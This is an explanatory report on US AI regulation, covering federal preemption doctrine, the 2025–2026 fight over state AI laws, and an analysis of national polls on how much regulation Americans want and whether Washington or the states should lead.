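# AI regulation in the United States: public demand for legal guardrails and the fight over federal preemption of state laws

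## Who can make AI rules in the United States, and what preemption means

The federal government and the states share the power to regulate artificial intelligence, and so far the states have used it far more. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), state lawmakers have addressed how chatbots deal with children, how employers use AI systems and what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe. Many people in Washington and the technology industry would like a single national rule to displace much of this state regulation. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's November 2025 demand for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

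Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Most of the political fight over AI law since 2025 concerns how much state law to preempt and what, if anything, Congress should replace it with.

### Binding rules and who can make them

A rule on AI is binding when the law attaches a cost to breaking it: a penalty that a public official can seek, or a liability that an injured person can sue over. A voluntary commitment carries no such cost. A developer that promises to test its models before release can shorten the tests next year, and nobody can fine it for the change. (A false promise is another matter, since the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, can pursue companies that deceive their customers.)

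A rule is not binding just because the government wrote it. According to Jung, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, help agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for AI. Companies could ignore these practices, but a private document can acquire legal force. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 that would make developers of large AI models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies, ABC News reported.

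Congress has broader power to make binding rules than any other body. It can regulate the whole country, assign enforcement to an agency, give injured people a right to sue, and override state laws that stand in the way. The Constitution gives Congress only specific powers, but these include regulating commerce among the states, which easily covers a product that companies sell nationwide over the internet.

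Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. Likewise, a presidential order can displace a state law only if it is based on a statute or the president's own constitutional powers.

States hold what courts call the police power. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service legal primer for members of Congress, describes it as a general power of governing that includes regulation for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power. A state can therefore regulate chatbots without federal authorization, as long as its law complies with the Constitution and is not preempted by valid federal law.

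A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, usually enforces the resulting statutes and can often bring cases under older consumer-protection laws. The same office defends the state's laws against legal challenges. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), in *Preemption*, counts preemption among the most important issues these offices litigate.

Courts also make binding rules. Judges developed most of American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, case by case, and it applies to sellers of AI products much as it does to sellers of other products. Older statutes on fraud, discrimination and competition also apply to AI. Relying on lawsuits has a weakness, since they usually come after the harm. The Congressional Research Service cites defenders of this approach, who reply that regulators cannot foresee every danger in a business and that lawsuits fill the gaps.

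### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

When the federal government and a state both have power over the same subject, their rules for a company will sometimes conflict. All preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it.

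The Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, but courts must determine how far a particular federal statute extends by asking what Congress intended. The Supreme Court calls congressional purpose the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it mainly in the statute's text. Preemption is express when Congress spells out which state laws it means to displace. Otherwise, a court may infer that intent from the statute's structure and purpose, and find that state law conflicts with federal law or that federal law occupies the whole field.

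The federal medical device statute shows how express preemption works. It bars states from imposing any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones and that relates to its safety or effectiveness. Small differences in wording can change what such a clause covers. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court normally reads "requirement" to include the duties that judges have developed in tort law, so a clause like this can block an injured patient's lawsuit as well as a state statute. By contrast, a federal boating law preempts any state "law or regulation" that differs from the federal rules, and the Court held that this wording does not preempt injury suits. Under the device clause, states may still impose duties that match the federal ones in substance and let injured people collect damages when a company breaks them.

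Conflict preemption can override a state law even if the federal law has no clause saying that it preempts state law. The simplest case is when a company cannot obey both laws at once. In an example from the Supreme Court, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%. Nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state, so the state law would have to give way.

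Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original. When patients sued generic manufacturers under state law over missing warnings, the Supreme Court held in 2011 and again in 2013 that federal law preempted the claims because the manufacturers could not change their labels on their own. The Court ruled this way even though the manufacturers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration for help or stopped selling the drug. A brand-name manufacturer had lost a similar argument in 2009 because federal law allowed it to strengthen its own warnings.

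A state law can also conflict with federal law by obstructing what Congress or an agency was trying to do, even if a company could easily obey both. Lawyers call this obstacle preemption, and the leading example is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a suit over a car that had no driver's-side airbag. Federal rules then let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. The Department of Transportation wanted that variety, partly to keep costs down and partly to let the public get used to airbags. Honda could have installed an airbag without breaking any federal rule, but the Court held that federal law preempted the suit because a state-law duty to install airbags would have taken away the choice.

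*Geier* gives judges a lot of discretion to find state lawsuits preempted, but the Court has not always done so. In 2011 it allowed a similar suit over a Mazda seatbelt. Federal rules gave the carmaker a choice there too, but the Court did not regard that choice as a significant federal objective. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected the Court's whole approach to obstacle preemption as inconsistent with the Constitution.

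Field preemption is the broadest kind. It applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress left no room for the states. A state law in such a field is invalid even if it agrees with federal law. For example, federal law requires foreign nationals to carry registration documents, and Arizona made it a state crime to break that requirement. Arizona had only added its own penalty to an existing federal duty, but the Supreme Court struck the provision down in 2012 because federal law completely occupied the field of registration.

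Courts are wary of inferring field preemption. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has refused to do so merely because a federal scheme is comprehensive, and that it has drawn some fields narrowly, including nuclear safety. California could still forbid new nuclear plants until a state agency found an adequate way to dispose of their spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic rather than safety-related. State laws that apply to businesses in general also tend to survive better than laws that single out the regulated industry. For example, state antitrust law survived a preemption challenge when applied to natural gas pipelines.

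Jung argues that the Young–Cantwell bill, by making a federal centre the hub for voluntary best practices, would enable agencies to occupy the entire field of AI regulation and so preempt state AI laws by implication. Under the existing cases, this argument looks unlikely to succeed, because practices that no company has to follow are weak evidence that Congress meant to bar every state from regulating AI.

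### The presumption against preemption

Since a 1947 case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court has often presumed that federal law leaves the states' historic police powers alone unless Congress's "clear and manifest purpose" was to override them. Under this presumption, a state can win a close case when the evidence of Congress's intention is unclear.

It is hard to say how much a state can rely on the presumption against preemption. The Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone of preemption law but has also decided a series of preemption cases without mentioning it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a federal statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that view, while one has kept the presumption for subjects that states have historically regulated. The Court has also appeared to set the presumption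 aside in areas where the federal government has long had a significant presence, such as maritime commerce.

State AI laws can involve both the states' traditional police power and matters of national concern. A state law against fraud with cloned voices is an ordinary use of the police power, applied to a new tool. A state rule on how a developer must manage the risks of a model it offers worldwide is still safety regulation, but a judge could more easily see it as a national matter. Anyone drafting a federal AI bill would be prudent to assume that its text will decide most cases, and that a court may resolve any vagueness in a way the drafters did not expect.

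### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The kinds of preemption describe how federal law displaces state law. Legislators more often argue about how much freedom the states will keep, and they use different terms for that.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. The federal law on electronic payments, for example, lets states give consumers greater protection than it does. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. California imposed rules on slaughterhouses that went beyond the federal meat-inspection rules. Slaughterhouses could have complied with both, but the federal statute barred any state requirement "in addition to, or different than" its own, so the Supreme Court struck down the California rules.

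A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing laws on a subject, usually for a set number of years. The best-known precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, so the original sunset, or expiration date, mattered little. Unlike a ceiling, which gives companies a federal rule to obey, a moratorium can remove state rules without replacing them.

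Bills can mix these forms. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 combined a national framework with a three-year ban on state regulation aimed specifically at the development of AI models. According to Jung, it preserved state laws of general applicability and state laws on how companies offer and use AI products after deployment. A provision that preserves state laws in this way is called a savings clause. Savings clauses help states, but a court can still find that federal law blocks stricter state rules that the text appears to allow. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause that preserved common-law liability, and the Court held that it placed no special burden on a company arguing for implied preemption.

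The same vocabulary helps to sort out what people in the debate want. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a discussion in Washington on 1 December 2026 at which all three speakers agreed that AI needs more oversight:

- Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wanted a harmonized standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. In practice that requires some kind of ceiling.
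- Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption, which is close to a floor.
- Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, preferred to divide the subject: catastrophic risks that cross state lines for Washington, and matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

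Fiefia also objected to a three-year preemption provision in a pending federal bill on frontier models, the most advanced large, general-purpose AI systems. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said.

### The law at the end of 2026

Congress has passed one narrow law that deals directly with AI-generated content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers both real and synthetic images and took effect immediately, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

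A second part of the Act, which took effect a year later, applies to platforms. Orrick's law firm guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), broadly describes these as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' own content. Platforms must give people a way to request removal of an image, and must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026, after its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation.

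The Act covers only one kind of harmful content, and its duties fall on the people who publish an image and the platforms that host it. Building a model that can produce such images does not violate the Act. Federal and state rules on AI can coexist here, because almost every state has its own criminal deepfake law and the Act, according to IAPP, adds a layer on top of them.

Beyond that, Congress had not acted by autumn 2026. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. The states kept legislating. A policy director at the Future of Privacy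 Forum, a nonprofit that tracks state AI bills, told the Associated Press in June that legislators had introduced more of them in 2026 than in 2025.

### Timeline

- **June–July 2025:** Senator Ted Cruz seeks to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill; the Senate rejects it 99–1.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **9 January 2026:** The Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws.
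- **March 2026:** The White House publishes a legislative framework that calls for preemption; Senator Marsha Blackburn releases a draft bill.
- **April 2026:** The company xAI sues to block Colorado's AI Act, the Justice Department joins the case, and a federal court halts enforcement.
- **4 June 2026:** Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
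- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- **3 November 2026:** Midterm elections leave Democrats set to hold both chambers from January, as Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes.

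## How much regulation Americans say they want

In most national surveys from 2026, about two-thirds to three-quarters of Americans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, and only about one in ten wanted it to do less. Republicans mostly wanted more regulation too, though by smaller margins than Democrats. But in a June poll for The Center Square, a news service, only 45% of registered voters said there was "too little" government regulation of AI, at least 20 points below what other pollsters found with similar questions.

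The best surveys choose respondents at random, often from a panel recruited by mail from randomly selected addresses. Their margin of error measures how far chance in selecting respondents is likely to have moved the result. It does not cover errors from badly worded questions. Other polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and their results can be very inaccurate. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

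### Whether the government is doing enough

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. People who feared AI were the most likely to want more regulation, but 43% of the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country also said the government had done too little.

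In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults said in March that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 13% said it was, and 13% gave no opinion. The only answers offered were "enough" and "not enough", so anyone who thought the government already regulated AI too much had to answer "enough". The question therefore cannot separate people who want fewer rules from those who are satisfied.

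The highest figure came in October from a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people for a podcast on AI and data centers. In that survey, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

Two pollsters with different political reputations found similar levels of support for regulating AI. In October, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In September, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* from Rasmussen Reports, which has a conservative reputation.

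Answers about urgency are harder to interpret. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, including 84% of those aged 65 and over and 69% of those under 30. That 77% could include both voters who want strict new safety rules and voters who want Congress to override existing state laws.

### Speed, and what people would give up for safety

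Several pollsters have asked about the pace of AI rather than about law. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a September survey of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow.

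In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, while 16% were not sure. Many more people were undecided in Pew's survey than in AP-NORC's, but the "too quickly" share was almost the same, which suggests that this opinion is fairly firm.

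Other polls put the share who think AI is moving too fast higher and lower. A YouGov poll for the *Economist* found 71%, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. The lowest figure was half of 1,502 registered voters, reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*. That poll was commissioned for a new organization that Alex Bores launched in September. Bores is an advocate whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress in New York, so his organization's poll might have been expected to show a higher figure.

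People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want a law about it. They may prefer that companies slow down voluntarily, or doubt that the government could help.

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology, conducted the earliest large poll to test whether Americans would still want AI rules if those rules had a downside. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain" rules on safety and data security, even if AI capabilities then developed "more slowly". Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% of adults also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

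The May 2026 Fox News poll offered a similar choice, and 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, while 19% said the opposite. Almost everyone in the Fox poll chose a side, but one in nine people in Gallup's did not, so the 80% does not seem to depend on pressing undecided people for an answer.

Both questions have flaws, though. Few people would oppose the "public interest." The trade-off is also vague, since "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade, and neither question mentioned higher prices or lost jobs. Gallup's word "maintain" implies that there were already AI safety rules to keep, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute. People content with existing law and people who wanted strict new legislation could both have chosen that answer. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which rules people had in mind.

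When AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be high priorities for the government. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to each of these goals and to promoting technological innovation. This suggests that many people would like both safety and innovation. Questions that force a choice between the two indicate which one they would prioritize.

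### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats want more regulation than Republicans in every one of these surveys, but the size of the gap varies a great deal.

| Survey | Dates | Sample and margin of error | Answer | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 Mar 2026 | 1,330 adults, ±3.5 | Government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
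| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 Mar 2026 | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 | Government is not doing enough | 74% | 88% | 80% | 59% |
| The Center Square | 1–4 June 2026 | 2,585 registered voters | Too little government regulation | 45% | 53% | 41% | 37% |
| Millman | Oct 2026 | 2,980 people | Government is doing too little | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | – | Want more regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
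| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, ±3 | Public interest before innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI slows | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Labow | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |

The parties differ by 16 to 29 points when pollsters ask people to judge what the government is doing, but by only 6 to 13 points when they ask what policy people would prefer. A likely reason is that in 2026 "the government" meant a Republican administration. Some Democrats who said it was doing too little were probably expressing a view of Donald Trump as well as of AI, and some Republicans were probably defending him. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the parties also differed by 22 points on the AP-NORC question on pace, which did not ask about the government.

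Majority support for more regulation is less certain among Republicans than among Americans overall. In the first Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation, but only about 500 Republicans were surveyed, so the margin of error for that figure is five or six points. Quinnipiac, Navigator and USC found clearer Republican majorities, while The Center Square found only 37% support among Republicans.

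Figures for independents are even less reliable, because most people who call themselves independent lean toward a party and many pollsters count them as partisans, leaving few in the independent group. The May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes just 115 independents, 72% of whom said "too little". The center later sorted its respondents differently and added people who had named no party. The August edition includes 162 independents from the same spring interviews, 61% of whom said "too little". The summer figure was also 61%, so comparing it with the original 72% would wrongly suggest a sharp drop in support.

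### Change over time

Demand for AI regulation has risen in polls where the same pollster repeats the same question, the most reliable way to measure a trend. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% by March 2026. In Navigator's, the share who want more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

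The Annenberg center interviewed a second sample of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the spring. The share saying "too little" rose from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about seven, so there may have been no change. Among people who answered both times, the rise was slightly larger, but its interval also includes zero.

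The panel was large enough to detect a big shift. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, well outside the margin of error. In Quinnipiac's results, feelings about AI also changed faster than views on regulation. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year, while the share wanting more regulation rose by five points.

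One reason for the slow growth may be that demand for regulation was already high. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because differences between the surveys could easily produce the apparent drop to 65% in early 2026 and the jump to 76% by October. The questions that were repeated over time suggest that a large majority already favored regulation and has grown a little.

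### Support for particular rules

Legislators cannot tell from general demand for regulation which rules to put in a bill. Support for particular rules is also high, but many of the survey questions leave out whether the rule would be binding.

Advocates often cite Gallup's finding that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations, and Public Citizen uses it as a heading in its collection of polls. But only 54% said the US government should create rules for the companies. Almost as many, 53%, thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules, and 16% would let each company write its own. (People could evidently pick more than one answer.) So the 97% includes people who would be satisfied with voluntary commitments.

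The same survey asked who should test AI systems before release, and 72% chose independent experts, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. Of these results, this is the closest to a measure of support for independent audits, but it does not show that 72% want a law requiring them.

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates for oversight of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about government review in June 2026. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% supported a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their wide release, including 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents. The margin of error was 4.2 points. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for federal review. The phrase "formal review process" does not specify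 whether the government could stop a release, and without that power, the review would be much weaker than many supporters may have expected.

An even larger share of Americans, 86%, supported independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Support for a federal AI agency depends a lot on how the pollster asks. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Independent experts came first with 48%. These results are compatible because a person can favor an agency when a pollster proposes one and still put it fourth on a list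 of alternatives. The lower number is probably a better guide to how many people would object if Congress chose a different design.

The best evidence for a specific binding rule concerns political advertising. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked how the federal government should handle AI-generated images and audio in political ads:

- 38% wanted a complete ban;
- 45% wanted the government to require disclosure;
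- 11% wanted no regulation.

On this question, respondents could choose a federal ban, a federal disclosure requirement or neither. Altogether, 83% chose one of the two rules. Democrats and Republicans disagreed only about how strict the rule should be. More Democrats favored a ban than disclosure, while Republicans leaned toward disclosure. In each party, 12% wanted no rule.

On child protection, the Annenberg results measure worry more than support for any law. In the summer of 2026, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years, and 11% expected a positive one. Rules to protect children would plausibly be popular, but people who share the worry could still disagree about age checks or limits on chatbots. None of these results show how many Americans want to let injured people sue AI developers, a separate question from whether a regulator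 should act.

Some of the most striking numbers come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI. It found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers can prove that advanced AI is safe.

In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters in states with competitive Senate races and in ten closely fought House districts. According to its *New Polling*, 81% in both groups preferred regulatory guardrails, while only 6% in the states and 8% in the districts preferred no regulation. These are not national figures, and the respondents came from online panels. The question also had no separate option for people who think existing law is about right. They don't favor "no regulation", so "guardrails" is the natural answer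 for them. Annenberg's three-way question included an option for this view, and about a quarter of its respondents chose it in the spring.

### Why one poll found 45% and another 65%

In the first Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents answered "too little", compared with 45% in the Center Square poll, conducted by Noble Predictive Insights. The two questions look nearly the same, since both offer "too little", "about the right amount" and "too much" as answers.

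Much of the difference comes from people without an opinion. In the Center Square poll 18% were not sure, against 1% in the Annenberg survey. Leaving these people out gives:

- Center Square: 45 ÷ (45 + 23 + 13) ≈ 56%
- Annenberg, spring: 65 ÷ (65 + 26 + 8) ≈ 66%

The gap falls from 20 points to 10. Annenberg's summer survey, which is closer in time to the Center Square poll, gives a larger gap, but that gap also shrinks, from 23 points (68% against 45%) to about 13 (about 69% against 56%).

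This calculation assumes that the undecided would split like everyone else if pressed for an answer, though they might not. If all of them had said "too little", the Center Square figure would have reached 63%, still slightly below Annenberg's.

Noble's larger share of respondents without an opinion probably reflects how it asked the question, since pollsters get many more "don't know" answers when they offer that option openly. In the spring Annenberg survey, only 1% were not sure whether the government had done enough, but 33% were not sure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. The second question is harder, but the size of the gap suggests that respondents could see a "not sure" option only for that question. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's March poll, 13% gave no opinion on whether the government was doing enough. When interviewers asked whether the people leading AI development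 represented the respondent's interests, and offered not knowing enough as an answer, 46% chose it.

The remaining 10 to 14 points are harder to explain. The wording may have had some effect. Annenberg asked what the government "has done", while The Center Square described its result as a view of the amount of "government regulation", a phrase that some conservatives dislike whatever the subject. Annenberg also interviewed adult citizens, while Noble interviewed registered voters. That difference probably matters little, because Fox News and other pollsters have found strong demand for regulation among registered voters.

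Age is a better clue to why the two polls differ. In the Center Square poll, 37% of people aged 18 to 29 said "too little", compared with 55% of those over 65. The summer Annenberg survey found 74% among the youngest group and 70% among the oldest. The gap between the polls is 37 points for young adults but only about 15 for older people. Perhaps young people were more likely to choose "not sure", or perhaps the polls reached different kinds of young people. In its news report, The Center Square does not explain how Noble recruited its sample. If Noble used an opt-in panel, the young respondents' answers would be particularly suspect because of the error that Roser describes.

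Few Americans want less AI regulation, even in the poll with the lower support for regulation, where 45% of respondents said "too little" and 13% said "too much". The share who want less regulation was 8% in both Annenberg surveys and 12% in Navigator's. This share is the most stable result in the polling, but whether a poll finds that a majority of all Americans want more regulation depends partly on how many undecided people the pollster presses to answer.

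### Agreement bias and knowledge of the law

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, particularly if they have not thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this agreement bias or acquiescence. A pollster can measure it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 70% of one half agree that the government should review AI models before release, and 50% of the other half agree that companies should be free to release them without review, then many people are agreeing with whichever statement they are given.

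Agreement bias could inflate support for proposals that people judged one at a time, such as the AI Policy Institute's review process, Quinnipiac's safety standards and the Future of Life Institute's pause. It is much less of a problem when "more" and "less" are equally easy answers, as in the Annenberg and Navigator questions, or when the choices are competing policies, as in Quinnipiac's question on political ads. So the broad preference for more regulation does not depend on agreement bias, though the exact level of support for a pause or a review process might.

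Another difficulty is that few people know what AI laws already exist. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said "hardly anything". Presumably people know even less about AI laws. The Annenberg question also refers to "the government" without specifying federal or state, so a Californian who answered "too little" might have been thinking of Congress or never have heard of California's AI laws.

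Demand for regulation is hardly weaker among people who are better educated or more familiar with AI, which suggests that ignorance does not explain most of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of people with a four-year college degree said the government was not doing enough, against 71% of people without one. In the summer Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy AI users said "too little", compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, and USC found that 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little.

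These comparisons are only a partial test, because using a chatbot every day does not teach people what Colorado requires of employers. Better information could also move opinion either way, since some people might be reassured to learn how many AI laws the states have passed and others might be alarmed at how little Congress has done. People who do not know the current rules can still sincerely want stricter ones, but their answers give lawmakers little idea of how much stricter the rules should be.

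## Whether Americans want Washington or the states to decide

More Americans want the federal government to lead on AI regulation than want the states to, but in most polls voters also oppose a ban on state AI laws. The figures advocates quote can seem to contradict each other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's first 2026 survey found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead and 15% wanted state governments to. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports almost exactly the reverse, with voters trusting the states over the federal government by more than three to one. In a December poll of voters by Fox News (2025), no answer got more than 28%.

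Poll results appear to conflict mostly because pollsters have asked different questions. They have asked which level of government should lead, whom people trust, whether Congress should ban state laws, and whether people would prefer one national standard. Someone can consistently want Washington to lead and oppose a ban on state laws.

Groups with a stake in the preemption fight paid for much of the polling. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) presents a survey by Echelon Insights. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children and technology, had just led 77 organizations in asking Congress to reject the 2025 moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* comes from a conservative think tank that has warned against preemption, and Demand Progress'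 *National AI Toplines* (2025) comes from a progressive advocacy group. On the other side, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports a Morning Consult survey for a technology trade association. All of these sponsors could choose their questions, which let them get helpful results without falsifying anything.

The table sets the questions side by side. "Washington" means an answer that favors federal leadership, federal officials or limits on the states.

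| Kind of question | Poll | What people had to judge | Washington | States | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar 2026 | Whether federal or state governments should "take the lead" | 52% | 15% | Not sure 33% |
| Whom people trust | Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Whether they trust lawmakers in Washington or state and local leaders more | 15% | 53% | 32% |
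| Whom people trust | Fox News, Dec 2025 | Whom they "trust most to regulate" AI | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 26% | Tech industry 28%, no regulation 11% |
| Ban on state laws | Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year ban on state regulation in the budget bill | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| Ban on state laws | Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% | 55% | Not sure 27% |
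| Ban on state laws | Institute for Family Studies, Nov 2025 | A provision in "a military spending bill" to block state regulation | 19% | 57% | Not sure 24% |
| Ban on state laws | Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | Whether states should "be allowed to make their own laws" on AI | 35% | 52% | Not sure 12% |
| One national standard | TechNet, Nov 2025 | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% | 29% | None offered |
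| One national standard | Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | A single standard that states cannot add to, or a federal minimum that they can | 34% | 53% | Not sure 13% |

### Who should lead, and whom people trust

Annenberg asked who should lead AI regulation, not who should be the only regulator. People who wanted Congress to write the main rules and the states to add to them would naturally have answered "the federal government". Annenberg also did not mention a ban on state AI laws or tell respondents that states had already passed some.

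A third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure, so only a narrow majority favored federal leadership. Among those who chose a side, 78% chose Washington. Democrats favored Washington over the states by 57% to 15%, and Republicans by 48% to 15%. Support for state leadership was equally low in both parties, even though Republicans have traditionally been more protective of state power.

Public Citizen's three-to-one figure comes from the Echelon poll, which interviewed 1,022 voters on 20–22 May 2025, as the House was passing the moratorium. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* reported that 53% trusted state and local leaders more to regulate AI appropriately, 15% trusted federal lawmakers more, and nearly a third gave neither answer.

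That question compares politicians rather than levels of government, and members of Congress are unpopular. In the Fox poll, 36% of voters approved of the job Democrats in Congress were doing, and 38% approved of the Republicans. Public Citizen describes the choice as one between "state and local leaders" and "politicians in Congress". If Echelon used those words with respondents, they would have tilted the answers further toward the states.

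Fox also asked about trust, but offered four possible regulators and the option of no regulation. The top three answers were the tech industry at 28%, state governments at 26% and Congress at 24%. The poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so these gaps are too small to show which of the three was ahead.

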